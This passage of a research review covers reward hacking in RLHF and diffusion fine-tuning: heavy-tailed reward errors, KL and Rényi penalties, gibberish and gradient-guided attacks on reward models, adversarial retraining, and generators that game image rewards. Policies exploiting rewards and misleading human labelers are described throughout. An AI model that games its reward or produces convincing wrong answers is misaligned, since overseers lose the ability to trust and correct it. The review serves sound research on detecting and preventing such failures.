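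Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a true value V that has no upper limit, V at the optimum grows without limit as the penalty's weight β approaches zero. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with V between −1 and 1 but none for the others. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet because only mediocre responses can have large errors, selecting for ever higher scores U eventually selects only those responses, and the average V returns to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and value explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

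### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for the random sequences and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous.

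Samples of this size reveal little about events as rare as one in a billion, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a faster version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7.

A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.4 nats, and its average reward would be 0.026 points higher. With the same KL, a policy could instead produce only the best of every 630,000 ordinary responses, which would raise the average by almost five standard deviations if the scores were normally distributed. By the earlier formula, the string would dominate the policy's output only if β were below 0.002.

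The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with an artificial reward that included a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the penalty to keep the KL near a target of 0.5. The proxy reward still rose above a billion, and the responses filled up with "the". This shows that the failure can happen in RLHF, but the researchers had added the heavy tail themselves. They note that clipping the reward, a common precaution, would have prevented the failure.

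### Does the gibberish result change the picture?

Kwa and colleagues cautioned that a stronger search might find higher scores. Two years later, the gibberish attack found them, and its lead over good answers was ten times the gain from the best string on Starling. The comparison is rough because the two reward models use different scales, but the result makes it less likely that the scores of nonsense stay modest.

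Zhang and colleagues' attack doesn't establish that the rewards have a heavy tail, because that depends on how high the rewards are relative to how improbable the text is, and they didn't measure the gibberish's probability under an ordinary policy. If its surprisal under that policy averaged even one nat per token, a 2,048-token response could take over only if β, the penalty's weight, were below 0.013. They also trained their attack model without a penalty (β = 0), so their success doesn't show that it could have overcome one.

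*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) ran the same kind of attack with a KL penalty at β = 1. The gold reward rose and then collapsed, and the proxy's scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires a stronger property, which an exponential distribution lacks even though its tail is also heavier than a normal distribution's.

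The scrambling probably also helped the attack succeed despite the penalty. If the penalty applies to the text before scrambling, as the original attack's updates do, gibberish incurs no larger penalty than the readable text it was made from, whereas an ordinary policy would be penalized for the gibberish itself.

The same paper found that replacing KL with Rényi divergence made the gold reward more stable. For a setting α above 1, this alternative is

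(1 / (α − 1)) × log Σ π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)

A penalty based on Rényi divergence increases much more than a KL penalty when a very rare response becomes an occasional one. Raising the probability of one response from 10^−14 to 1% adds 0.27 nats of KL divergence but 23 nats of Rényi divergence with α = 2. This rules out the policies in Kwa and colleagues' proof, which keep KL divergence low by using extreme responses only rarely. Under either measure, the penalty would still be small for a misconception that the reference model already repeats in 20% of its answers.

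### Training with a weaker penalty or none

Developers have reason to avoid a strong penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that the usual penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly but also restricts what the policy can learn. It proposes a penalty on the reward model's internal representations instead.

Another option is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the policy after k rounds would be proportional to π_ref × e^(kr/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. With β = 2, this effective penalty would fall to about 0.67 in the third round, below the 0.82 at which the seven-token exploit takes over. Real training may behave better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such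 resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. The paper's preferred method, which steers training toward solutions where small parameter changes have less effect, outperformed a KL penalty and prevented policies from exploiting an LLM judge on mathematics tasks.

Some training recipes drop the penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, sets β to zero and cites earlier work suggesting that this can improve performance. Without the penalty, the optimum is whichever response scores highest, however improbable it was at the start, and only the limits of the search keep the policy from reaching it. Those limits weaken as training continues. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly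 quadrupled the divergence.

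## Does retraining the reward model close off the exploits?

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from the reward model's errors, but it does not correct them. Developers can also correct the errors during training. They have people judge new responses from the current policy, retrain the reward model with those judgments added to its data, and continue training the policy against the updated reward model.

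This is the basis of the strongest objection to the argument. In an online debate with Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, a critic argued that RLHF doesn't need a reward model that withstands every attack. It only needs one that is right about the responses the current policy writes. The correction would work like this:

1. Reinforcement learning finds an exploit, and the policy begins to use it.
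2. The exploit turns up among the responses that people judge.
3. They mark it down, and the reward model learns from their judgments.
4. The exploit stops earning reward, and the cycle repeats with the next one.

Many other exploits remain, but the policy isn't writing them. An attacker who can choose any input benefits from the reward model's largest error anywhere, whereas training depends on the average error over the policy's responses, weighted by each response's probability. If the reward model overrates a string by 1,000 points but the policy writes it with probability 10^−60, the string adds only 10^−57 points to that average.

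On this view, a fragile reward model only needs more labels. The critic expected larger models to need fewer, because they tend to learn more from each example. Gleave largely accepted this for standard RLHF, provided that people keep labeling throughout. He also agreed that errors left in the reward model at the end don't matter if the policy has learned the right behavior, since the policy is what the developer keeps. They disagreed about how many labels the process would take and what happens when people can't judge the responses.

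### How many labels would it take?

Gleave worried that the number of labels needed might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem instead of linearly. Suppose a response can have any of 20 superficial features, such as a heading or a compliment, and the reward model makes errors on combinations of them. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. People might have to label all of them if each label corrects only one combination, but 20 labels could be enough if each one trains the reward model to ignore a feature.

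Gleave doubted that the corrections would generalize so well. Deliberately training models on adversarial examples makes them more robust but still leaves them very vulnerable, and he saw no reason why RLHF's accidental version should work better. The critic answered that RLHF was already a commercial success. Gleave thought this might reflect the tasks people had chosen. RLHF may need few labels to bring out an ability the original model already has, but many more to teach a new one.

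Developers also have to collect labels in time to catch an exploit. If an exploit appears in one response out of 1,000 and people label 500 responses, they have only a 39% chance of seeing it. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the policy went from coherent solutions to empty responses in about 20 steps, so a developer who collected labels every 50 steps could have missed the whole change.

If retraining the reward model never closes off exploits as fast as the policy finds them, the policy may move from one exploit to the next without improving. Gleave conceded that such a policy would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". The critic added that developers would have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

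Gleave's remaining worry about exploits that people do catch was that rewarding bad behavior, even briefly, might strengthen a part of the network that works against the developer's aims. Later corrections might remove that part or merely train it to hide better. The critic saw no reason why a model rewarded for a series of different exploits should generalize in this way.

Gleave also suggested a way to avoid the problem. A developer trains the policy for a while, has people label its responses and updates the reward model. The developer then discards that policy and repeats the training from the last saved copy, using the corrected reward model. The policy the developer keeps has never earned reward for the exploits people caught. Gleave expected this to take many more labels than standard RLHF.

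The critic also suggested training the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to fool. Gleave suspected that the problem would continue in a less visible form. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms supports him, since it found that quality rose and then fell, as it does with reward models.

### Text that also fools the labeler

Retraining the reward model doesn't close off an exploit that the people labeling responses fail to recognize. If they approve convincing wrong answers, training on more of their labels strengthens the reward model's error.

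This problem occurs in practice. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF. Taking a majority vote can increase the error rate. If each person independently has a 65% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of 11 people will accept it about 85% of the time.

Gleave argued that the critic's case fails when responses are too complex for people to judge, because people can't correct them. Developers would then need scalable oversight, which FAR.AI's table rates as risky as RLHF, and the policy could exploit the AI systems that help with the judging. Gleave described one possible solution, a helper model that imitates human judgment where it can and answers "I don't know" to adversarial examples, which the oversight procedure would handle separately. But the helper would have to recognize adversarial examples,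 a problem Gleave considered far from solved, though perhaps easier than making a model fully robust.

Convincing errors remain the serious worry, because people can correct cruder exploits once they appear. The KL penalty is also weakest against convincing errors.

### Training an attacker on disagreement

In adversarial training, developers search for exploits before the policy finds them, then train the reward model to give them low scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates the search with Adv-RM, which trains a language model to attack a reward model.

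The attacker needs to find responses that score well but are bad, and no person is available to say which ones are bad. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead. Let R₁ be the score from the target, R₂ the score from the other reward model, and T the average R₁ of ordinary responses to the prompt. If R₁ is above T, the attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

Otherwise, the attacker gets R₁ minus a constant large enough to keep the reward below that of any successful attack. The researchers put both reward models on the same scale and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the other model earns 31 points, while a good answer that scores 2 on both earns −18. The attacker therefore learns to write text that the two models disagree about as much as possible.

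Disagreement is informative about response quality only when it is extreme. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacker's responses.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had four people compare the responses. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred a response that people considered worse. For comparison, they also tested policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

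| Reward model | Weakness found by the attacker | Success of the attacker | Success of overlong ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the user's prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from about 50 comparisons, so most could be off by about ten points. Even so, the largest model, with 340 billion parameters, was clearly vulnerable despite its size. The attacks mixed readable text with nonsense. A policy could easily learn to leave out punctuation, but it would rarely insert gibberish in the middle of an answer.

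The last column fits the earlier evidence that ordinary training and deliberate search find different kinds of responses. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, an attack counted only if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it far below. The attacker met this standard on every new prompt, but policies from overlong ordinary training met it on only 1.3%. Those policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

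Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, but an LLM judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24%. A developer who used the LLM judge's labels instead of human ones could have left most of these errors uncorrected.

### How much longer did training stay stable?

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary response as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then trained a new attacker against it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

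RLHF kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps with the repaired reward model as with an ordinary one. But the best policy was only slightly better, at least in the experiments with a gold model, so the main benefit was that the policy declined later and less. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

Adding far more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attacks because they were too similar. Similarly, Li and colleagues' hardened Omni-Judge became more robust when they balanced the kinds of attack string in its training data.

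The new attackers do test the repaired model, but they all used the same definition of success. This definition treats an exploit that both reward models overrate as a good answer, so the attacker loses points for writing it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such exploits. These may be common, because reward models trained on human preferences can all learn to overrate the flattery and confident errors that people reward. Two rounds of failed attacks are therefore weak evidence about the exploits that people are least able to correct.

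### Attacking the retrained model in other ways

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Adv-RM's repaired models had not been tested against the standard attacks on text classifiers. They tested reward models against several of these attacks after adversarial training. They also studied the models that search engines use to rank documents, which have similar weaknesses because they also turn a text into a score.

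The main training method makes a small change to a response y, producing ỹ, and penalizes the reward model if the change raises the score:

max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²

The penalty is zero if the score stays the same or falls. The researchers combined three versions of this training: one with character and word edits, one with token swaps chosen using the model's gradient, and one with inserted sentences. They also trained the model to withstand small changes to its internal representation of each token.

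They then attacked a reward model with three billion parameters. In three of the attacks, a program edited a response that people had rejected until it outscored the one they had chosen. At each step, the program tried 256 edited versions and kept the best 16. It ran for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 attempts per response. In the fourth attack, the program inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response, and any rise in the score counted as a success.

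| Attack | Success before adversarial training | Success after combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen with the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The training nearly eliminated the inserted-sentence errors and made the nonsense attacks harder, but it did little to stop the attack that produces the most readable text. The average number of steps for that attack rose from 49 to 83. It uses a language model to suggest only words that fit the context, so its text is closer to what a policy might generate. Some swaps may change what a response says, so a few of the successes may not be reward model errors.

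Training on paraphrases, which Wu and colleagues had used to make scores more consistent, lowered the success rates of the three editing attacks by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. It taught the reward model to score two sensible versions of an answer alike, but not how to score an answer that the edits had turned into nonsense.

Tamber and colleagues warn that a weak attack can make a defense look much better than it is. Adversarial training appeared to help a search model far more when they used about a sixteenth as many attempts as in the full attack. The warning also applies to Adv-RM, whose attack stopped working after two rounds, because a stronger search might have found more exploits.

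They also tested three Skywork reward models with one, three and eight billion parameters, each trained on 26 million comparisons. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack, and attacks that inserted sentences worked more often on the larger models. Three models is a small sample, but these results don't support the idea that reward models become more robust just by getting larger.

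The RLHF results are more favorable to Gleave's critic. The researchers trained eight-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against one that had received the combined training, then had an LLM judge compare the policies' answers. The policy trained against the more robust model won 46.3% of the comparisons and lost 42.6% with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% with a coefficient of 0.02. The policies trained against the more robust model also tended to stay closer to the reference model.

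A reward model can therefore fail against most deliberate attacks and still train a better policy. The critic would expect this, since the policies generated only four responses per prompt and never ran anything like a search with 131,000 attempts. But the gains are modest, and the LLM judge may share some of the reward model's errors.

### Searching only for readable failures

If policies mostly find exploits in readable text, a developer might do better to look for them there. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do this with a method called REFORM, which they tested on two datasets of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers.

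To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a language model on the human comparisons with every preference reversed, so that it tends to write what people rejected. It then writes a response one token at a time. At each step, REFORM considers the five most probable tokens and chooses the token t that maximizes

r(x, y + t) + α log π⁻(t | x, y)

Here y is the response so far and π⁻ is the model trained on reversed preferences. The first term favors a high reward, the second favors natural text, and α sets the balance. A similar search finds good responses with low scores.

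Because the method scores unfinished responses as if they were complete, it would probably miss an exploit like Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, which scored badly until its last few hundred tokens. According to the first version of *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), raising the five-token limit to ten or more uncovered more bad responses with high scores but made the text less readable.

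Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model was most confident about, and added the failures to the data with corrected labels. This enlarged each dataset by about 10%. Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered comparisons from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

For the second collection, training the existing reward model on the new failures alone, to save time, reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. A developer who corrects exploits as they appear therefore can't train on the latest batch alone, because the reward model may lose what it learned from the older comparisons.

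REFORM's test of robustness is weaker than the other two. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained model on four fixed kinds of alteration (padding, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspellings) and did not search it for new failures. The retrained model lost less accuracy on average, though it did slightly worse with capitalized words. According to the formula in the paper's first version, the test alters the response that people preferred and checks whether it still scores higher than the rejected one. It therefore detects scores that are too low, not the overly high scores that an exploit needs.

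Policies trained against the retrained reward model were about as fluent as before and somewhat less harmful, according to another language model. Pathmanathan and Huang don't expect the reward model alone to keep odd text out of the policy's answers. They rely on the KL penalty and the original model's tendencies for that, so their method supplements the penalty.

### Where do the corrected labels come from?

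Each of these three methods used a rule to decide which response was better, without having people label the failures before retraining. Adv-RM assumes that an ordinary response is better than an attack on which two reward models disagree. Tamber and colleagues' training assumes that a random edit never improves a response, and REFORM assumes that a model trained on reversed preferences writes bad answers.

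Such rules take little effort and work well for gibberish, missing punctuation and stray sentences. They are much less useful for convincing errors, because someone has to notice that an answer is wrong before labeling it wrong. Known correct answers would help, as they did for Wen and colleagues, but developers mostly use reward models for questions that have no answer key.

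## Do image generators have the same freedom?

An image generator also directly produces the input that its reward model scores, so if the argument about text is sound, it should hold for images too. Image reward models may even be easier to exploit, because developers can compute how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score and use the result to adjust the generator.

### From noise to a picture

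Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to captioned images, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. Training minimizes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

where ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy image, c the caption, t the amount of noise and ε_θ the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps. The network receives the user's prompt at every step, so the picture usually ends up matching it.

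This stage is imitation. The network learns to make pictures like those in its training data, and no reward model scores the results.

Developers can then fine-tune the generator against a reward model r(x₀, c), which scores the finished picture x₀ for the prompt c. *ImageReward* (2023) describes one trained on 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) were also trained on people's choices between pictures. The LAION aesthetics predictor was trained on 176,000 ratings and scores a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt.

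### What reaches the reward model

Stable Diffusion, an open generator used in many of these experiments, doesn't remove noise from pixels. As *HERO* (2024) explains, it works on a latent, which is a compressed representation of the picture, and a decoder turns the finished latent into an image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent has 16,384 numbers and the image has 786,432, three for each pixel. Many reward models then shrink the picture, often to 224 by 224 pixels, because they are built on CLIP, a network that relates images to text and takes small inputs. If l is the latent, D the decoder and P the shrinking, the reward model scores

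z = P(D(l))

The decoder can produce only a small part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so it rules out far more than a language model's token conversion, which preserves the text. In the two main early studies, the researchers left the decoder unchanged during fine-tuning, so every exploit had to be an image the original decoder could produce. Shrinking the image also merges about five pixels into one, which weakens any pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

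But the decoder and the shrinking work the same way every time, unlike the light and camera angle in the 3D-printed turtle experiment, so training can adapt to them. The generator also still controls the whole picture. The program can pass the picture to the reward model without saving it as a compressed file, a step that would remove some faint detail.

### Learning from scores or from gradients

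Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used only the scores of finished pictures. Their method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a random choice, much like a language model's choice of a token. The update is proportional to the average of

r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where the sum covers all the steps and p is the probability density that the generator gave to the step it took. In practice, the researchers first adjusted each score for the average and spread of scores for the same prompt. The method works with any reward that a program can compute, including the size of the picture file.

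Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, instead passed the reward model's gradient into the generator. Their method, DRaFT, uses the chain rule:

∇_θ r(x₀, c) = Σ (∂r/∂xᵢ) × ∇_θ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is one color value of one pixel, and θ stands for the generator's parameters. The factor ∂r/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score rises as xᵢ increases, and ∇_θ xᵢ is the change in the parameters that would increase xᵢ. Training with the gradient uses one number for every color value in a picture, instead of a single score for the whole picture.

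DRaFT computes the same kind of gradient as an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a turtle for a rifle. But DRaFT uses it to change the generator, and so every image the generator will make, rather than a single image.

A token can't change slightly the way a pixel can. A language model picks "cat" or "dog" and nothing in between, so the gradient can't pass through the choice. Greedy Coordinate Gradient can therefore use the gradient only to suggest token swaps.

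With the LAION predictor as the reward, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached a score of 7.4 after evaluating 50,000 pictures. Clark and colleagues got these DDPO results directly from Black's team, because the original experiments with this reward had a bug.

Passing the gradient through more of the process does not always help. On a benchmark scored by the second version of HPS, the original Stable Diffusion averaged 0.270. Passing the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps raised the average to 0.303, but using only the last step raised it to 0.347. Clark and colleagues found that gradients can become extremely large over many steps. ReFL, an earlier method from *ImageReward*, stops at a random late step, has the network predict the finished picture, and passes the gradient through that prediction. It scored 0.343.

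By FAR.AI's criteria, a gradient method is better equipped to exploit a reward model than standard RLHF, because it uses the reward model's parameters as well as trial and error. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier researchers who suspected that gradient methods make reward hacking easier for this reason. But reinforcement learning has this problem too. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes both methods as prone to collapsing onto a very small subset of pictures. The two are hard to compare because a gradient method raises the score much more over the same number of pictures. A fair test would compare generators that had reached the same score.

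### Written words, one style and cat fur

Black and colleagues found one of the clearest exploits while training an image generator with DDPO. To encourage pictures that matched their prompts, they had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe each picture. The reward was the similarity between this description and the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add text to the picture that resembled the requested number. One picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

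The misspelling suggests how training could reach this exploit. If LLaVA accepts rough lettering, the generator can earn some reward before it spells a word correctly, then improve the letters gradually. The exploit needs little special freedom, since a person could hold a handwritten sign up to a camera. It is also easy to spot, but Black and colleagues give examples without a rate, so it's unclear how common it became.

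With the LAION predictor as the reward, DDPO changed a generator's output from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so this style reflected a real preference in the data, and the generator used it for every animal. With DRaFT, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical.

Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this collapse with dropout, randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in part of the predictor during training, but the pictures still converged. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* explains that dropout doesn't help because it only replaces one reward with another, which training then maximizes. Adding a reward for differences between pictures made them more varied but less attractive.

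The collapse can happen even if the reward model scores every picture correctly. If one picture scores slightly higher than all the others, a generator gets the highest average score by making only that one. People might like that picture as much as its score predicts and still dislike getting it every time. More accurate scores for individual pictures wouldn't solve this, but a penalty for diverging from the original generator could, because the original makes varied pictures.

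High scores on one reward model also carried over poorly to another. On the HPS benchmark, training on HPS with the best version of DRaFT raised the average score from 0.270 to 0.354. Training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large. Some of this gap is expected, because the two reward models learned from different people's choices, and the training prompts may also have contributed. But the gap suggests that much of a large gain on one reward model is specific to that model.

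Clark and colleagues also trained a generator to fool an image classifier, which is the closest of these experiments to a standard adversarial attack. The prompt asked for a mouse, for example, and the reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The generator learned to draw animals with the shape of a mouse and the texture of a cat. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies heavily on texture. An attacker who sets every pixel in a photograph can often fool a classifier without any visible change, but this generator visibly changed the animals' fur.

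### Do newer generators still learn exploits?

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a newer generator that writes a picture as a sequence of tokens, much like a language model. They used four rewards: HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a model fine-tuned to check whether a picture matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

With HPS, the pictures became vivid and oversaturated, and scores on several measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. With the detector or ORM, the generator tended to produce simple scenes built around the requested objects. All four rewards led to structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining two rewards helped only partly.

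The researchers then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible structural errors, and checked which picture each reward model preferred.

| Reward model | Preferred the clean picture | Gave equal scores | Preferred the flawed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA, an image quality measure | 104 | 0 | 98 |
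| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward, the researchers' own | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS and DeQA did little better than chance, and the LAION predictor did worse. If a reward model doesn't lower the score for an extra limb, training a generator on that score does little to prevent one.

ArtifactReward is a vision-language model instructed to say whether a picture contains unrealistic errors. A program refined the instruction using about 200 example pictures. The reward is the probability that the model answers no. Adding this reward to HPS raised realism on a benchmark called WISE from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. ArtifactReward still preferred the flawed picture in 39 pairs, so an image generator trained on it for longer might learn to exploit it too.

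Training on the rewards improved the generators as well as introducing errors. Even without ArtifactReward, every trained generator scored between 0.33 and 0.38 overall on WISE, compared with 0.28 for the original.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much less damage. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards the picture. These generators normally follow a fixed path from their starting noise, so the researchers added randomness to give reinforcement learning different attempts to compare. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions, and from 59% to 92% on a test of legible writing in pictures. Four automatic measures of picture quality hardly changed.

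Those four measures were the LAION predictor, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. In a test by Hong and colleagues, all four often failed to score a clean picture higher than one with structural errors. Stable scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that such errors did not increase. However, Hong and colleagues selected their pictures to show errors, and the measures may be better at detecting other kinds of damage.

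Liu and colleagues credit a KL penalty with preventing most of the reward hacking. For their generator, the penalty at each step is proportional to

‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

where v_θ is the direction that the trained network predicts and v_ref the direction that the original would predict. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality measures held up but the pictures lost their variety. With a suitable penalty, the generator eventually reached a similar reward and kept its picture quality. They conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments with text.

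Clark and colleagues had less success with a KL penalty. Scaling down the changes that training made to the generator, for example to 75% of their size, worked better than the penalty or early stopping. Their penalty covered only the last denoising step, which may explain part of the difference.

Other recent work suggests that the problem is not solved. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses an adversarially trained reward, which is similar to retraining a reward model on the policy's own responses, but still finds that training on PickScore tends to reduce picture quality. *PAST* (August 2026), a paper on faster diffusion models, describes reward hacking in such models as unresolved.

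### Could some exploits be invisible?

A person can spot written words, oversaturated colors, extra limbs or cat fur in a single picture, but has to look at many pictures to notice a loss of variety. Annotators usually compare two pictures at a time, so they could approve every picture without noticing that they are all alike.

None of these studies shows a fine-tuned generator exploiting the reward model with patterns too faint for people to see, which would be the closest match to what an input-space attacker does. The decoder may be unable to draw many such patterns, and shrinking the picture may erase others. A generator also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may learn a general style more easily than a precise pattern that has to fit each picture.

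The studies were not well designed to find invisible exploits, either. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) counts a rise in scores as reward hacking if people judge the pictures to be worse or see undesirable patterns in them. This definition would miss an invisible pattern that raised the score of a mediocre picture without making it look worse.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, come closer to testing the idea. They treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack and measure how much a tiny change to a picture can lower its score:

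S = average of [ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ] over pictures x

where the minimum covers all changes δ below a fixed size. They call S the sharpness of the reward. A large S means that the score depends heavily on small details.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with a version of DRaFT and tracked sharpness (S) throughout. Higher sharpness correlated with lower scores from two other reward models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This would fit a generator that increasingly relies on details people don't care about. But sharpness and the scores both changed during training, so the correlations don't show that one caused the other. The researchers also used reward models instead of human judges, and the damaged pictures they present are visibly worse.

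To reduce reward hacking, Kim and Sim train the generator on the lowest score in a small neighborhood of each picture instead of the picture's own score. They estimate this lowest score by taking one small step against the gradient, and they apply a similar change to the generator's parameters. A pattern that loses its high score after a tiny change therefore gets little reward. They report that this reduced reward hacking with several generators and gradient methods.

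A KL penalty is less suited to preventing faint patterns in images. The penalty in Flow-GRPO grows with the square of the change in the network's prediction, so halving the change reduces the penalty to a quarter. In contrast, a language model's penalty for a rare token is the same whether or not a reader would notice the token.

### Would the most face-like picture look human?

Image generators also became an example in a debate about whether AI systems can learn human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could lead to a terrible future. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators don't leave out the nose, and almost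 none of the faces on a website of generated portraits looked badly wrong to her, although she had once seen one made of green goo. She suggested that a system that learned her values as well as generators learn faces might act on them better than she does.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was not convinced. He wanted to see whether the picture a system scores as most face-like would look human. Generators normally produce a typical face, but he was concerned about AI systems that search for an extreme.

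A commenter answered that diffusion models don't search for such an extreme, however much computing power they use. They sample from the distribution of pictures that fit the prompt, so more training makes the faces more realistic. Others pointed out that Grace's portraits came from an older kind of generator, a generative adversarial network. Its training uses a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. They said a hard search for the picture that the discriminator rates most likely to be a face would probably produce something horrifying. The first commenter agreed, but said people don't use generators that way unless they want a horrifying picture.

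The two sides were describing generators with different training goals, which correspond to opposite extremes of β, the weight of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the optimum is the original generator, which imitates its training data, and as β nears zero, the optimum becomes a generator that makes almost nothing but the highest-scoring pictures. *DeRaDiff* (2026) compares versions of the generator SDXL trained with values of β between these extremes. It rates the version at 2,000 as healthy, 750 as mildly reward-hacked, 500 as moderately so and 250 as severely so. The signs of reward hacking were drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and color.

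The commenter was therefore right about a generator trained only to imitate. Better imitation brings it closer to real photographs, with no reward model to exploit. One qualification is that generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt when they make a picture. Black and colleagues, for instance, combined the network's prediction with the prompt, ε_c, and without it, ε₀, as

5ε_c − 4ε₀

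This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes pictures match their prompts better but no longer samples exactly from the learned distribution.

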